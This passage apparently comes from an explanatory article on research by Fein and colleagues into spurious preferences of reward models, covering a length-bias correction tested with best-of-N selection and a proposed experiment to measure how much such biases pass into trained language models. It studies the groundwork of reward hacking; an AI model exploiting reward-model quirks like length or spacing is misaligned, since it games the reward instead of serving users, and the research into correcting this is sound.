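Their experiment closest to training used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. With 64 candidates per prompt, the length correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04 on general questions. On maths problems, accuracy rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Like training, best-of-N selection depends on what the language model writes, so a preference for triple spaces would have no effect if none of the 64 answers had them.

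Fein and colleagues did not examine how far language models learn these biases in training. The derivation suggests a way to find out, which is to measure R(A) on counterfactual pairs, train one language model on the original reward and another on the corrected one, and compare the log odds that the two models give to the same pairs. At the optimum, the difference in log odds should equal the change in R(A) divided by β, and any shortfall would show how much of the preference that training had failed to pass on.
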